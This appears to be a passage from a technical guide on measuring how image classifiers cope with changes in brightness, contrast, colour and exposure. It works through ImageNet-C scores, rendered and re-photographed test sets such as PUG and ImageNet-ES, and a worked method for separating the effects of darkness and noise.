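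A score of 100 means that a classifier makes as many errors as AlexNet. ResNet-50 scores 57 for brightness and 71 for contrast, so it makes 57 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on brightened pictures and 71 per cent as many on pictures with altered contrast. Its actual error rate for each corruption is the score, read as a percentage, multiplied by AlexNet's error rate, which Hendrycks and Dietterich list.

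A second measure, the relative corruption error, counts only the errors that the alteration adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9 per cent of the unaltered pictures, and AlexNet misclassifies 43.5 per cent. The table shows the conversion, with JPEG compression for comparison.

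| | Brightness | Contrast | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's error, mean of five severities (%) | 56.5 | 85.3 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-50's corruption error | 57 | 71 | 77 |
| ResNet-50's own error (%) | 32 | 61 | 47 |
| Errors added by the corruption (points) | 8 | 37 | 23 |
| ResNet-50's relative corruption error | 62 | 89 | 132 |

ResNet-50 makes nearly twice as many errors on the contrast pictures, although the scores of 57 and 71 are fairly close. Loss of contrast also adds far more errors than JPEG compression, but compression has the worst relative score, 132, because it barely affects AlexNet and so makes the denominator small. Both measures are suitable for comparing networks on one corruption, but plain accuracy is better for comparing corruptions within one network.

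The reference network also varies between papers. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides a model's errors by those of a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. A score of 100 in that paper means the model makes as many errors as a strong modern network, so the scores are not comparable with those based on AlexNet.

Most papers average all 15 corruption errors into a mean corruption error. Brightness and contrast are only two of the 15. If ResNet-50's brightness error doubled from 57 to 114, its mean would rise only from 76.7 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich lowered the mean to 74.5 by equalising local histograms before classification, but one cannot tell from that alone whether the brightness or contrast errors fell. The mean can also mislead when comparing networks. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a mean of 104.4, worse than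 AlexNet's, but it does slightly better than AlexNet on brightness (97) and contrast (98). A supplier who cites a mean corruption error as evidence of robustness to lighting should also give the separate brightness and contrast errors, preferably for each severity.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, tests stability instead of accuracy. One of its sequences brightens a picture in small steps, and the score depends on how often the classifier's label changes between neighbouring frames. AlexNet's label changes in 4.89 per cent of cases, and ResNet-50's changes 62 per cent as often, or in about 3 per cent of cases. This matters in video, where a label that flickers as a cloud passes can be a nuisance even if most frames are labelled correctly.

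### Twenty-four levels of brightness

ImageNet-C doesn't darken any pictures, so testing for dim scenes requires a different alteration. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied the stored pixel values of 50,000 ImageNet pictures by 1 + B/10 and clipped the results at 255. B ranged from −5 to +19, giving 24 altered levels and the original (B = 0). The stops in the table are approximate and assume a tone curve with an exponent of 1/2.2. The other figures are accuracy in per cent.

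| B | Factor | Stops | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | 79.99 | 76.14 | 72.24 | 58.34 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 85.75 | 82.52 | 75.85 | 71.61 |
| +5 | 1.5 | +1.3 | 80.57 | 76.19 | 72.78 | 63.49 |
| +10 | 2 | +2.2 | 71.64 | 65.62 | 66.45 | 48.60 |
| +13 | 2.3 | +2.6 | 65.68 | 58.57 | 61.94 | 40.79 |
| +19 | 2.9 | +3.4 | 53.92 | 45.39 | 53.00 | 28.52 |

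Halving and doubling the stored values change brightness by the same number of stops, but doubling lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 14 points and halving by only 6, probably because of clipping. Doubling sets every value above 127 to the maximum, while halving merges neighbouring levels but otherwise leaves the picture intact.

The ranking of the networks also changes. On the original pictures GoogLeNet is almost ten points behind ResNet-50, but at B = +19 it is less than one point behind. It overtakes VGG-19 at B = +10. Accuracy on ordinary photographs could therefore be a poor guide to choosing a network for overexposed scenes.

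The absolute figures look too high. AlexNet classifies 71.6 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly here, compared with 56.5 per cent in Hendrycks and Dietterich, and ResNet-50 classifies 85.75 per cent correctly, compared with 76.1. Overlap between the test pictures and the networks' training pictures would explain this. Hu and colleagues say only that they drew 50 pictures at random from each ImageNet class. The shape of the curves is more reliable than their height, though testing on familiar pictures may also have made the decline look smaller. Despite the paper's title, the test contains no shadows, because it multiplies every pixel in a picture by the same factor.

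### Loss of contrast

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, tested 13 networks on the ImageNet validation pictures at seven levels of contrast. Their edit pulls pixel values towards mid-grey:

$$I_k = k\,I + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

Here I is the picture on a scale from 0 to 1 and k the share of the contrast that remains. Unlike the ImageNet-C version, it also shifts the overall brightness of very dark or very light pictures. Accuracy in per cent for five of the networks was:

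| Network | Full contrast | 50% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 77 | 77 | 74 | 49 | 0 |
| NASNetMobile | 73 | 73 | 66 | 27 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 70 | 69 | 53 | 15 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 74 | 69 | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71 | 68 | 38 | 5 | 0 |

InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 differ in accuracy by three points at full contrast and by 42 points at 5 per cent contrast. A test that stopped at half contrast would have shown only a small difference between them. ResNet-50's approximate accuracies at the five contrast levels used in ImageNet-C average about 40 per cent, close to the 39 per cent implied by its corruption error of 71.

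Differences in training probably explain much of InceptionV3's advantage in the table, since the downloadable versions came from different training procedures. In another experiment in the same work, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner trained InceptionV3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 from scratch under identical conditions, and the performance of all three declined at similar rates as contrast fell. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, made more difference than the architecture. A score therefore applies only to a particular set of weights, and a ResNet-50 from another supplier needs its own test.

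### Tints and rotated hues

To simulate tinted light, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner left one colour channel unchanged and multiplied the other two by 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, which makes the picture reddish, greenish or bluish. They published the results as curves averaged over the three tints, and noted that the VGG and DenseNet families did substantially better than the rest. The edit also darkens the picture. With a factor of 0.25, a grey surface loses half of its average pixel value, so some of the errors may come from dimming rather than tint. A tester can separate the two effects by adding a run that dims all three channels equally, with the same overall loss of brightness as in the tinted picture.

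Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, laid each of 27 flat colours over every picture, setting each of the three channels to 0, 127 or 255. They describe the colours as having a transparency of 0.4. If 0.4 is the weight of the colour C, each pixel I becomes 0.6 I + 0.4 C, so the overlay removes 40 per cent of the contrast as well as shifting the colour. Mid-grey, one of the 27, serves as a control because it lowers the contrast without adding a tint. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

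| Colour laid over the picture | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Mid-grey | 81.9 | 74.9 | 60.6 |
| Blue | 65.0 | 65.4 | 22.5 |
| Red | 62.8 | 67.0 | 24.6 |
| Green | 51.7 | 66.4 | 11.6 |
| Magenta | 49.3 | 67.3 | 12.1 |

The grey overlay lowers ResNet-50's score by 4 points and the green one by 34, so about 30 points of the loss come from the colour. Hu and Shi suggest that green lowers the score so much because the training set contains too many green pictures. Their guess does not explain why magenta, which contains no green, lowers ResNet-50's score slightly more than green does. The scores on unaltered pictures are as high as in the brightness test, so these test pictures may also overlap with the training pictures.

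An overlay is also a poor imitation of a coloured lamp. A black tyre stays black under a green lamp because it reflects almost no light, but a green overlay turns it dark green. The effect is closer to that of coloured haze or a reflection in a window.

The most recent of these tests is in *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026), which turned all colours in the ImageNet validation pictures round the colour wheel in steps of 36 degrees. It compared nine differently trained versions of one network, ResNet-34. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of six of these and an extra version that learned partly from a network trained on edge maps. Two others learned from a network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness.

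| Training of the ResNet-34 | Unaltered | Mean over ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| With random noise added | 74.4 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| With copies in the style of paintings | 72.2 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Against tiny worst-case pixel changes | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
| Labels plus event-camera network | 69.7 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Event-camera network alone | 53.5 | 52.4 | 52.6 |
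| Labels plus edge-map network | 71.1 | 66.1 | 65.1 |

The ten angles include zero, which leaves the picture unaltered. Without it, the ordinary network's mean accuracy is 60.5 per cent, a loss of 13.4 points. Wrong colours therefore reduce this network's accuracy slightly more than removing colour, which causes a reduction of 11.5 points.

Adversarial training, which trains a network against tiny worst-case changes, made the network less accurate under rotated hues than ordinary training did, so a certificate of adversarial robustness cannot replace a colour test. The network that learned only from the event-camera network lost about one point of accuracy, the smallest loss in the table, but only because it got nearly half of the unaltered pictures wrong. A report should therefore give the accuracy on unaltered pictures alongside the loss. Each version was trained only once, so differences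 of half a point mean little.

Rotating hue changes lightness as well as colour. Half a turn changes pure yellow to pure blue, which lowers its value in the standard greyscale conversion from 0.89 to 0.11. A yellow bird on a dark blue background can become a blue bird on a dark yellow background, with the contrast between them reversed. Such reversals may cause some of the errors.

### Imitating a wrong white-balance setting

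None of these edits produces the colours of a photograph taken with the wrong white balance. For example, a camera set for household bulbs (a colour temperature of about 2,850 kelvin) gives photographs taken in daylight a blue cast. Multiplying the colour channels of a finished photograph does not reproduce such a cast, for the same reason that it does not fully remove one.

Afifi and Brown built an emulator that learns the change from examples. They started from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other renderings from the same raw data: five colour temperatures (2,850, 3,800, 5,500, 6,500 and 7,500 kelvin) in two photo styles. For each pair of correct and altered pictures they computed nine terms from every pixel,

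$$\varphi = (R,\ G,\ B,\ RG,\ RB,\ GB,\ R^2,\ G^2,\ B^2)$$

and fitted the table M of 3 × 9 numbers that makes Mφ as close as possible to the altered colours. One row of M gives the new red value, one the new green and one the new blue.

Multiplying the channels uses only three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The extra terms let the change in one channel depend on the other channels and on the pixel's brightness. For instance, a row could give R' = 1.3R − 0.3R². This raises a red value of 0.2 by 24 per cent and one of 0.8 by 6 per cent, and leaves 1 unchanged. A plain factor of 1.24 would push 0.9 above the maximum of 1. Since φ contains no constant term, black stays black, as it should under a coloured lamp.

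To alter a new photograph, the emulator finds examples with a similar distribution of colours, whatever objects they show. It compares pictures by condensing each one's colour histogram to 55 numbers, then blends the nearest examples' tables with weights proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is an example's distance from the new photograph and σ is 0.25. With two examples at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the first gets about 65 per cent of the weight and the second 35 per cent.

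Afifi and Brown applied all ten renderings to the ImageNet validation set, apart from 899 greyscale pictures, which produced 491,010 test images. The accuracy of six networks fell by these amounts:

| Network | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19 | 10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.9 |

The networks differ widely in overall accuracy, but their losses are within one point of each other. Each loss is an average over ten renderings, and for most photographs one of the five colour temperatures is close to the correct one, so the loss at the worst setting must be more than 10 or 11 points. Part of the average loss may also come from the change of photo style, which the published figures do not separate from the white-balance error. In the same work, networks that label every pixel of a scene lost less, about 2.5 points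 of pixel accuracy.

All six networks date from 2016 or earlier, and apparently no one has published results from running the emulator on current encoders. Its code is public, so a tester can use it to check a particular classifier. Afifi and Brown also used the emulator to make training pictures, so a tester may want to ask first whether the classifier's supplier did the same.

### People on the same pictures

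A drop in accuracy could mean that the edit has made the object unrecognisable to any network, so researchers also test people as a check. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed the same degraded images to people and to three networks. According to Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's summary of the contrast results, some networks held up much better than others, but all were less accurate once contrast fell to about 20 per cent.

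*Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) compared the accuracy of 63 people and three networks on pictures given false colours by an overlay in a primary colour. With the overlay, median accuracy fell from 85.7 to 81.0 per cent for the people and from 76.2 to 38.1 per cent for the networks. These percentages are all multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests about 21 pictures per condition. The median person would then have missed one more picture with the overlay, and the median network eight more.

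The networks' decline was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because there were only three networks and they differed greatly. The human result is more reliable. People could still recognise nearly all the objects they had recognised before, so the overlay had left enough information in the picture. These networks are from 2020 or earlier, and the gap between people and current networks may be narrower.

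### Scores for newer encoders

Current encoders do far better on ImageNet-C as a whole. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for its large encoder, which was trained on images without labels, and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, an encoder of the same type as CLIP. These figures appear to be mean corruption errors, on the same scale as ResNet-50's 76.7.

A model with an average this low can still do badly on one corruption. DINOv3 gets 11.6 per cent of unaltered ImageNet pictures wrong. If its error rate stayed the same on 14 of the corruptions, it could get 70 per cent of the contrast images wrong and still average 19.6. Such a lopsided result is very unlikely, but only the separate score for contrast can rule it out.

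*Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) gives separate brightness scores for eight methods on CIFAR-10-C, a smaller version that applies the same corruptions to small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the range of accuracy in per cent. For DINOv3 and CLIP, it leaves out one method that failed on both encoders, with accuracies of about 17 and 38 per cent.

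| Encoder and corruption | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small), brightness | 78–85 | 77–85 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, brightness | 88–92 | 87–91 |
| ResNet-50, brightness | 72–84 | 72–82 |
| ResNet-50, contrast | 66–71 | 54–62 |

Raising the severity of the brightness change from 2 to 3 lowers every encoder's accuracy by about a point. The same step in contrast lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by roughly 10 points. Moderate brightening therefore seems a minor problem even for an old network, and contrast is the more useful test to run first when time is short. These figures can't be compared with results on full-size ImageNet-C, because the small edition has easier classes and its own corruption constants.

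*SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP's accuracy on two concepts under 19 corruptions. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across different versions of the encoder. Both imitate the grain of pictures taken in poor light, which is another effect that brightness tests leave out. For these encoders, that grain may reduce accuracy more than darkness does.

### What an edited photograph leaves out

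Digitally darkening a picture does not add the grain of a photo taken in dim light, because halving the stored values halves the noise along with the signal. ResNet-50's score of 80 per cent at B = −5 is therefore an optimistic estimate for a dim room. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's dusk simulation, which includes noise, is a better starting point.

These edits also cannot recover clipped detail, so darkening an overexposed sky only turns a white patch grey. Each edit gives the same new colour to all pixels in a picture that had the same original colour, so it cannot move a shadow, shift a highlight or light half of a face with a second lamp. Testing the effect of light direction requires rendered or re-photographed scenes.

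A classifier may also score well because it was trained on images altered in the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so if they do. They supply four extra corruptions, including a change of saturation, for use during development. But many standard training recipes include random changes of brightness, contrast and colour, and the web images used to train some encoders probably include many photographs to which someone had applied a filter.

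A table of results can omit whether a network was trained on altered pictures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports 52.4 per cent accuracy on contrast-altered pictures for a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, an older method of learning without labels, and 8.4 per cent for AlexNet. The DINO network is the upper reference in an experiment on learning from another network's labels, so it may have been trained on altered pictures with correct labels. Its score would then measure what such training can achieve, and would be weak evidence of how the encoder handles unfamiliar lighting.

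Before relying on a supplier's score, a buyer can ask for the list of alterations used in training and test the classifier on images with at least one lighting edit that is not on the list.

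## Separating lighting from other causes with rendered and re-photographed scenes

Editing a photograph changes only its pixel values, so any new errors must come from the edit. Field photographs taken at night often differ from daytime ones in subject, camera distance and background, as well as in lighting.

A difference in the mix of objects can also be mistaken for an effect of lighting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of vans and 75 per cent of cyclists, both by day and by night. If vans make up 80 per cent of the day pictures and 40 per cent of the night pictures, overall accuracy falls from 91 to 83 per cent, although darkness caused none of the errors. Comparing accuracy class by class corrects for the different mix, but it can't separate the effect of darkness from that of distance if the cyclists photographed at night were also further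 away.

Researchers have tried to hold such causes constant by rendering scenes on a computer, and by photographing the same pictures again under different lamps.

### Rendered scenes

A renderer computes a picture from 3D models of the objects, the lamps and the camera, so an experimenter can change one of them and keep the rest fixed. *PUG* (2023) describes several test sets that researchers at Meta made with Unreal Engine, software used for video games. One, PUG: ImageNet, has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Each image changes one factor and keeps the others at a default value. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six networks. "Turning" means rotating the object about its vertical axis.

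| Network | ImageNet photographs | Turning | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Base | 84.3 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

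The test doesn't separate the effect of light from that of the scene, so the far greater harm that light appears to do may come partly or entirely from the scene. The images for turning, size and texture all show the object on a bare salt flat, which Meta's researchers call the most basic background. The images for light show it in a different and busier scene, called Opera.

The description of the test set also refers to seven light intensities, but the listed values are white and six saturated colours: red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. The pure blue light contains no red or green. The column therefore measures accuracy under extreme colours, not under dim light.

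Without ResNet-50's score on the Opera images under white light, we can't tell how much the coloured lights lower its accuracy. Suppose it gets 29.5 per cent right under white light, the same as its average over all 64 backgrounds. The six coloured lights must then average about 11 per cent to give the published 13.6, so colour would lower accuracy by more than 18 points. If Opera is a hard scene and ResNet-50 gets only 15 per cent right there under white light, the coloured lights average 13.4 per cent and colour lowers accuracy by less than two points. The downloadable data list the scene and the light for every image, so a tester can score the white-light Opera images separately and use them as the baseline.

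Part of the loss in every column may come from the rendering itself. Meta's researchers checked this with ResNet-101. It classified at least one image correctly in 148 of the 151 classes, so they attribute most failures in those 148 to the changed factors. This check is lenient, because locomotives pass it with an accuracy of 0.31 per cent, about one image in 320. A stricter test would count an error against a factor only if the network recognised the same object in its default state.

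Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, varied the brightness of the light. They bought 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, and rendered them against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. On 36 ordinary views of each object, the classifier Inception-v3 was right 83 per cent of the time, slightly more often than on ImageNet photographs, so the renderings were good enough to recognise. They then placed the objects in random positions and orientations under white light at bright, medium and dark settings. The dark setting had a sixth of the bright setting's directional light and about a third of its ambient light.

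Across the three light settings, the median object was recognised in only 3.09 per cent of its poses. Alcorn and colleagues also compared each object's accuracy in its best and worst light, and the median difference was 2.29 percentage points. They conclude that the classifier fails on strange poses in any light, and the data support this.

With accuracy around 3 per cent, even a drop of a percentage point or two can reflect a substantial effect of light. For example, an object recognised in 4.2 per cent of poses in bright light, 3.1 per cent in medium light and 1.9 per cent in dark light would fit both medians, yet it would lose more than half of its correct answers between bright and dark light. The wrong answers also changed with the light. Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object in each light. Of all the labels on an object's three lists, typically only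 47 per cent were on all three.

To measure the effect of light, an experimenter should start from the ordinary views, where accuracy is high enough for a drop to show. Alcorn and colleagues rendered those views only in medium light. They also kept the lamp directly overhead throughout, so their experiment, like PUG: ImageNet, doesn't test the direction of the light.

3D Common Corruptions, a collection of test alterations from 2022, starts from real photographs. It uses the distance between the camera and each point in the scene, which the alterations in ImageNet-C ignore, so it can imitate a camera flash that lights near surfaces more than distant ones. Pose, class and background stay the same. For ordinary photographs, however, another network has to estimate the distances, and errors in these estimates put light in the wrong places.

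All of these classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The flaws in the comparisons still matter because they apply to any newer test of the same design.

### Photographing a screen

A rendered image has usually not passed through a real camera, with its noise, clipping and automatic settings. To include these effects, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large television in a dark room and photographed the screen 202,000 times with a Canon camera. Two ceiling lamps were either on or off. They called the collection ImageNet-ES, for "environment and sensor".

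Half of the pictures form the test set, with five from each of 200 classes. Under each lamp setting, each picture has five photographs taken with auto-exposure and 27 taken with manual settings. The manual settings combine three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three lens openings (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The brightest combination gives about 164,000 times the exposure of the darkest, a difference of about 17 stops. An ordinary camera covers about ten stops in one photograph, so some of these photographs are bound to be almost black or almost white.

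Every photograph of a given picture shows the same object in the same pose on the same background, so differences in accuracy between settings can't come from these or from the mix of classes.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, repeated the experiment with prints instead of a screen. A print reflects light, as most objects do, whereas a screen emits its own. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC, fixed each one 28 centimetres from the camera and photographed it under six lamp settings that differ in strength and direction. The resulting 192,000 photographs are called ImageNet-ES Diverse.

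The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best setting" is the manual setting with the highest accuracy on the screen photographs. "Fixed setting" is one manual setting for all prints and lamps, which Baek and colleagues chose for its average accuracy over all their networks and both collections. A print counts as recognised under a given lamp in the last column if the network got at least one of the 27 manual photographs right.

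| Network | Original picture | Screen, auto-exposure | Screen, best setting | Print, auto-exposure | Print, fixed setting | Print, any of 27 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 38.2 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-50, heavy augmentation | 87.0 | 53.2 | 84.0 | 36.2 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 83.8 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 89.0 | 30.8 | 53.6 | 74.6 |
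| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 94.7 | 45.5 | 74.6 | 87.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 92.8 |

The third column of figures comes from the 2024 paper and the rest from the 2025 paper. Where both papers report the same quantity for these networks, their figures differ by less than half a point.

With auto-exposure, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 86.0 per cent on the original images to 32.1 on photographs of a screen and 17.6 on photographs of prints. DINOv2-g, an encoder with over a billion parameters trained on a broad collection of images, falls much less, from 94.7 per cent to 84.3 and 62.8, but it still loses about a third of its accuracy on prints.

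### How much of the loss comes from the light

These drops combine the effects of at least three causes: the lamps changed, the camera set its exposure automatically, and every picture was displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed by a second camera before it reached the network.

Re-photographing pictures from a screen does little harm in itself. At the best manual setting, ResNet-50 reaches 80.1 per cent, about six points below its accuracy on the originals. Those pictures also passed through the screen and the second camera, so these can account for only about six of the 54 points lost with auto-exposure. The other 48 come from the settings that auto-exposure chose. DINOv2-g loses about half a point at the best setting, and ten points come from auto-exposure. Baek and colleagues chose the best setting using the test pictures themselves, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but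 with 1,000 pictures and 27 settings this should not change the result much.

The ceiling lamps had a small effect by comparison. With auto-exposure, ResNet-50 classified 34.4 per cent of images correctly with the lamps on and 30.0 per cent with them off. Across the networks that Baek and colleagues compared, the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with auto-exposure, and by up to 18 points at the most sensitive manual setting. These figures underestimate how lamps affect photographs of ordinary objects, because the images were shown on a bright screen, which reduces the effect of room light. A low score on ImageNet-ES with auto-exposure is therefore mainly evidence about exposure, and a supplier who presents it as a measure of robustness to room lighting is misreading it.

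The loss on the prints cannot be divided as cleanly. ResNet-50 loses 68 points with auto-exposure. The fixed setting recovers 21 of them even though it stays the same under all six lamps, so at least 21 points of the loss must come from auto-exposure.

Allowing any of the 27 settings recovers 45.5 points (last column), but this is an upper limit because the network gets 27 attempts at each print. By the same measure, ResNet-50 scores 92.4 per cent on the screen photographs, better than on the originals, so some of its successes are luck. Auto-exposure accounts for between 21 and 46 of the 68 points lost. The remaining 23 to 48 come from the printing, the second camera and effects of the lamps that no single exposure setting corrects. For DINOv2-g, auto-exposure accounts for 20 to 30 of the 32 points lost.

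A missing exposure level is unlikely to explain much of the remainder, because the 27 settings produce 27 different exposures and neighbouring ones are never more than 1.7 stops apart. Lack of light is a more likely explanation. At the shortest shutter time, ResNet-18, a smaller network, correctly classified 42.5 per cent of the photographs of the screen but only 0.6 per cent of those of the prints. A print under those lamps needs a longer shutter time or a higher ISO value, and a higher ISO value makes noise more visible.

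The experiment lacks a control in which the same prints are photographed under strong, even light at a good exposure, which would have separated errors caused by printing from those caused by lighting. Baek and colleagues tried several printing resolutions and types of paper to limit the damage from printing, but they don't report how many errors the printing alone causes. Anyone who repeats the experiment should run this control first and measure every later loss from its score.

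It is also unclear why the network failed on the automatic photographs, which looked fine to people. Some of the photographs of the screen taken at the best settings for the network were so light that people had trouble making out the object, so a picture that looks well exposed to a person may still fail because of its exposure. Auto-exposure changes the ISO value, shutter time and lens opening together, so its pictures can differ from the best ones in brightness, clipping and noise at once. Choosing camera settings to suit the network or adapting the network to the pictures may reduce the errors, but neither would show which of these differences caused them.

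Photographing a flat picture also can't change the shadows and highlights on the object, because the original photograph fixed them. A lamp on the left makes the left side of a print brighter, but it can't move the shadow under a nose or add a highlight to a car door. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographing a screen leaves out how light interacts with solid objects, and the same is true of prints. Testing that interaction requires real or rendered objects.

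### Annotated photographs

Another method is to look for what misclassified photographs have in common, without altering them. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) asked trained annotators to compare each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with three typical pictures of the same class, chosen because ResNet-50 had labelled them correctly with the highest confidence. The annotators ticked any of 16 differences that applied, including pose, background, texture, an object in the way, "brighter" and "darker". A text-matching program then used the annotators' written comments to choose one main difference for each picture.

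For each difference, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculated an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on pictures with this difference}}{\text{error rate on all pictures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the difference has no association with errors. For a vision transformer with an overall error rate of 16 per cent, texture, obstruction and subcategory (an unusual breed or type) had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got about a third of the pictures with each of these differences wrong. The pattern was similar in more than 2,200 networks of different designs and training methods. In a comparison of 209 of them, most did relatively well on both brighter and darker pictures.

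This can be consistent with the collapse of ResNet-50 on the re-photographed pictures, because ImageNet-X measures how differences correlate with errors in ImageNet's own photographs, few of which have unusual light. The annotators ticked "darker" for 515 of the 50,000 pictures and "brighter" for 95, compared with 39,862 for pose. Light was the main difference in only 168 pictures, 123 darker and 45 brighter.

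Even if the vision transformer had misclassified all 123 darker pictures, they would have made up only about 1.5 per cent of its 8,000 errors. A cause this rare in the test set can't explain many of the errors there, however harmful it is when it occurs. But darkness may affect nearly every picture taken in a car park at night.

The annotations also do not record how dark a picture is, so a photo slightly darker than typical gets the same label as one that is nearly black. People rarely upload nearly black photos, so most of the 515 pictures are probably only moderately dark. The manual settings in ImageNet-ES, by contrast, include exposures at which ResNet-50 classified about 5 per cent of images correctly.

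The ratios for light are also imprecise because there are so few pictures. At an error rate of 16 per cent, one would expect about 20 errors among the 123 darker pictures, give or take four by chance, so the ratio for darkness could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. The ratio for the 45 brighter pictures could be off by about 0.35. This imprecision may be why the results for darkness are inconsistent. Most of the 209 networks handled darkness well, yet elsewhere in the same work it is over-represented among the errors of both ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also find darkness linked to the transformer's errors on snakes and on a group made up of clothing and household appliances. If the 123 pictures are spread evenly over the 17 groups of classes, each group has about seven, far too few for a firm conclusion.

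An error ratio doesn't establish a cause. Dark pictures may show different backgrounds or poses from bright ones, and some apparent errors are mistakes in the ImageNet labels. The ratios are useful for deciding what to test next. If a buyer's pictures resemble ImageNet, unusual textures and obstructed objects are worth testing before lighting. The ImageNet-X ranking is of little use for pictures from a fixed camera that runs all night.

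### Finding the cause in a particular classifier

A tester with a set of failed pictures and a set of ordinary ones can also change one thing at a time. The accuracy figures in the following procedure are invented to show the calculation.

The procedure begins with brightness. The tester converts the stored values back to linear ones and computes the mean luminance of each picture, a measure of how bright it looks:

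$$Y = 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B$$

If the ordinary pictures average 0.18 and a misclassified one averages 0.02, multiplying its linear values by 9 brings it to the same level. This correction is 3.2 stops and makes the stored values about 2.7 times larger. If the classifier then gives the right answer, low brightness probably caused the error.

If the answer stays wrong, brightness may still have contributed, because the correction can't remove noise or restore clipped detail. The tester should therefore also darken the ordinary pictures to 0.02. These pictures have little noise, so any new errors must come from the darkness and the coarser rounding that goes with it. If a bright window or a black sky dominates the mean of the whole picture, it is better to match the luminance of the object alone.

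Brightness and noise usually change together in real scenes, so the next test separates them. It uses four versions of the same ordinary pictures:

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal brightness | 90 | 70 |
| Dark | 84 | 52 |

Darkness alone costs 6 points and noise alone costs 20. If their effects simply added up, the dark and noisy pictures would score 90 − 6 − 20 = 64 per cent. They score 52. The difference is called the interaction:

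$$52 - 84 - 70 + 90 = -12 \text{ points}$$

Darkness therefore lowers accuracy by 18 points on noisy pictures, three times as much as on clean ones. Of the total loss of 38 points, darkness alone causes 6, noise alone 20, and the two together a further 12. Going by the table, brightening the dark and noisy pictures could raise accuracy to 70 per cent at most, since the noise would remain. Removing the noise perfectly without brightening them could raise it to 84 per cent. Noise is the better target here, although no real filter removes it perfectly.

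The order of the edits matters when making the dark and noisy version. Suppose object and background differ by 0.20 and the typical noise is 0.05, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the tester adds the noise and then darkens the picture to a fifth, both numbers shrink and the ratio stays the same. If the tester darkens the picture first and then adds the same noise, the difference falls to 0.04 while the noise is still 0.05, so the object almost disappears. The second method would produce a large interaction between darkness and noise even if the classifier handled darkness perfectly.

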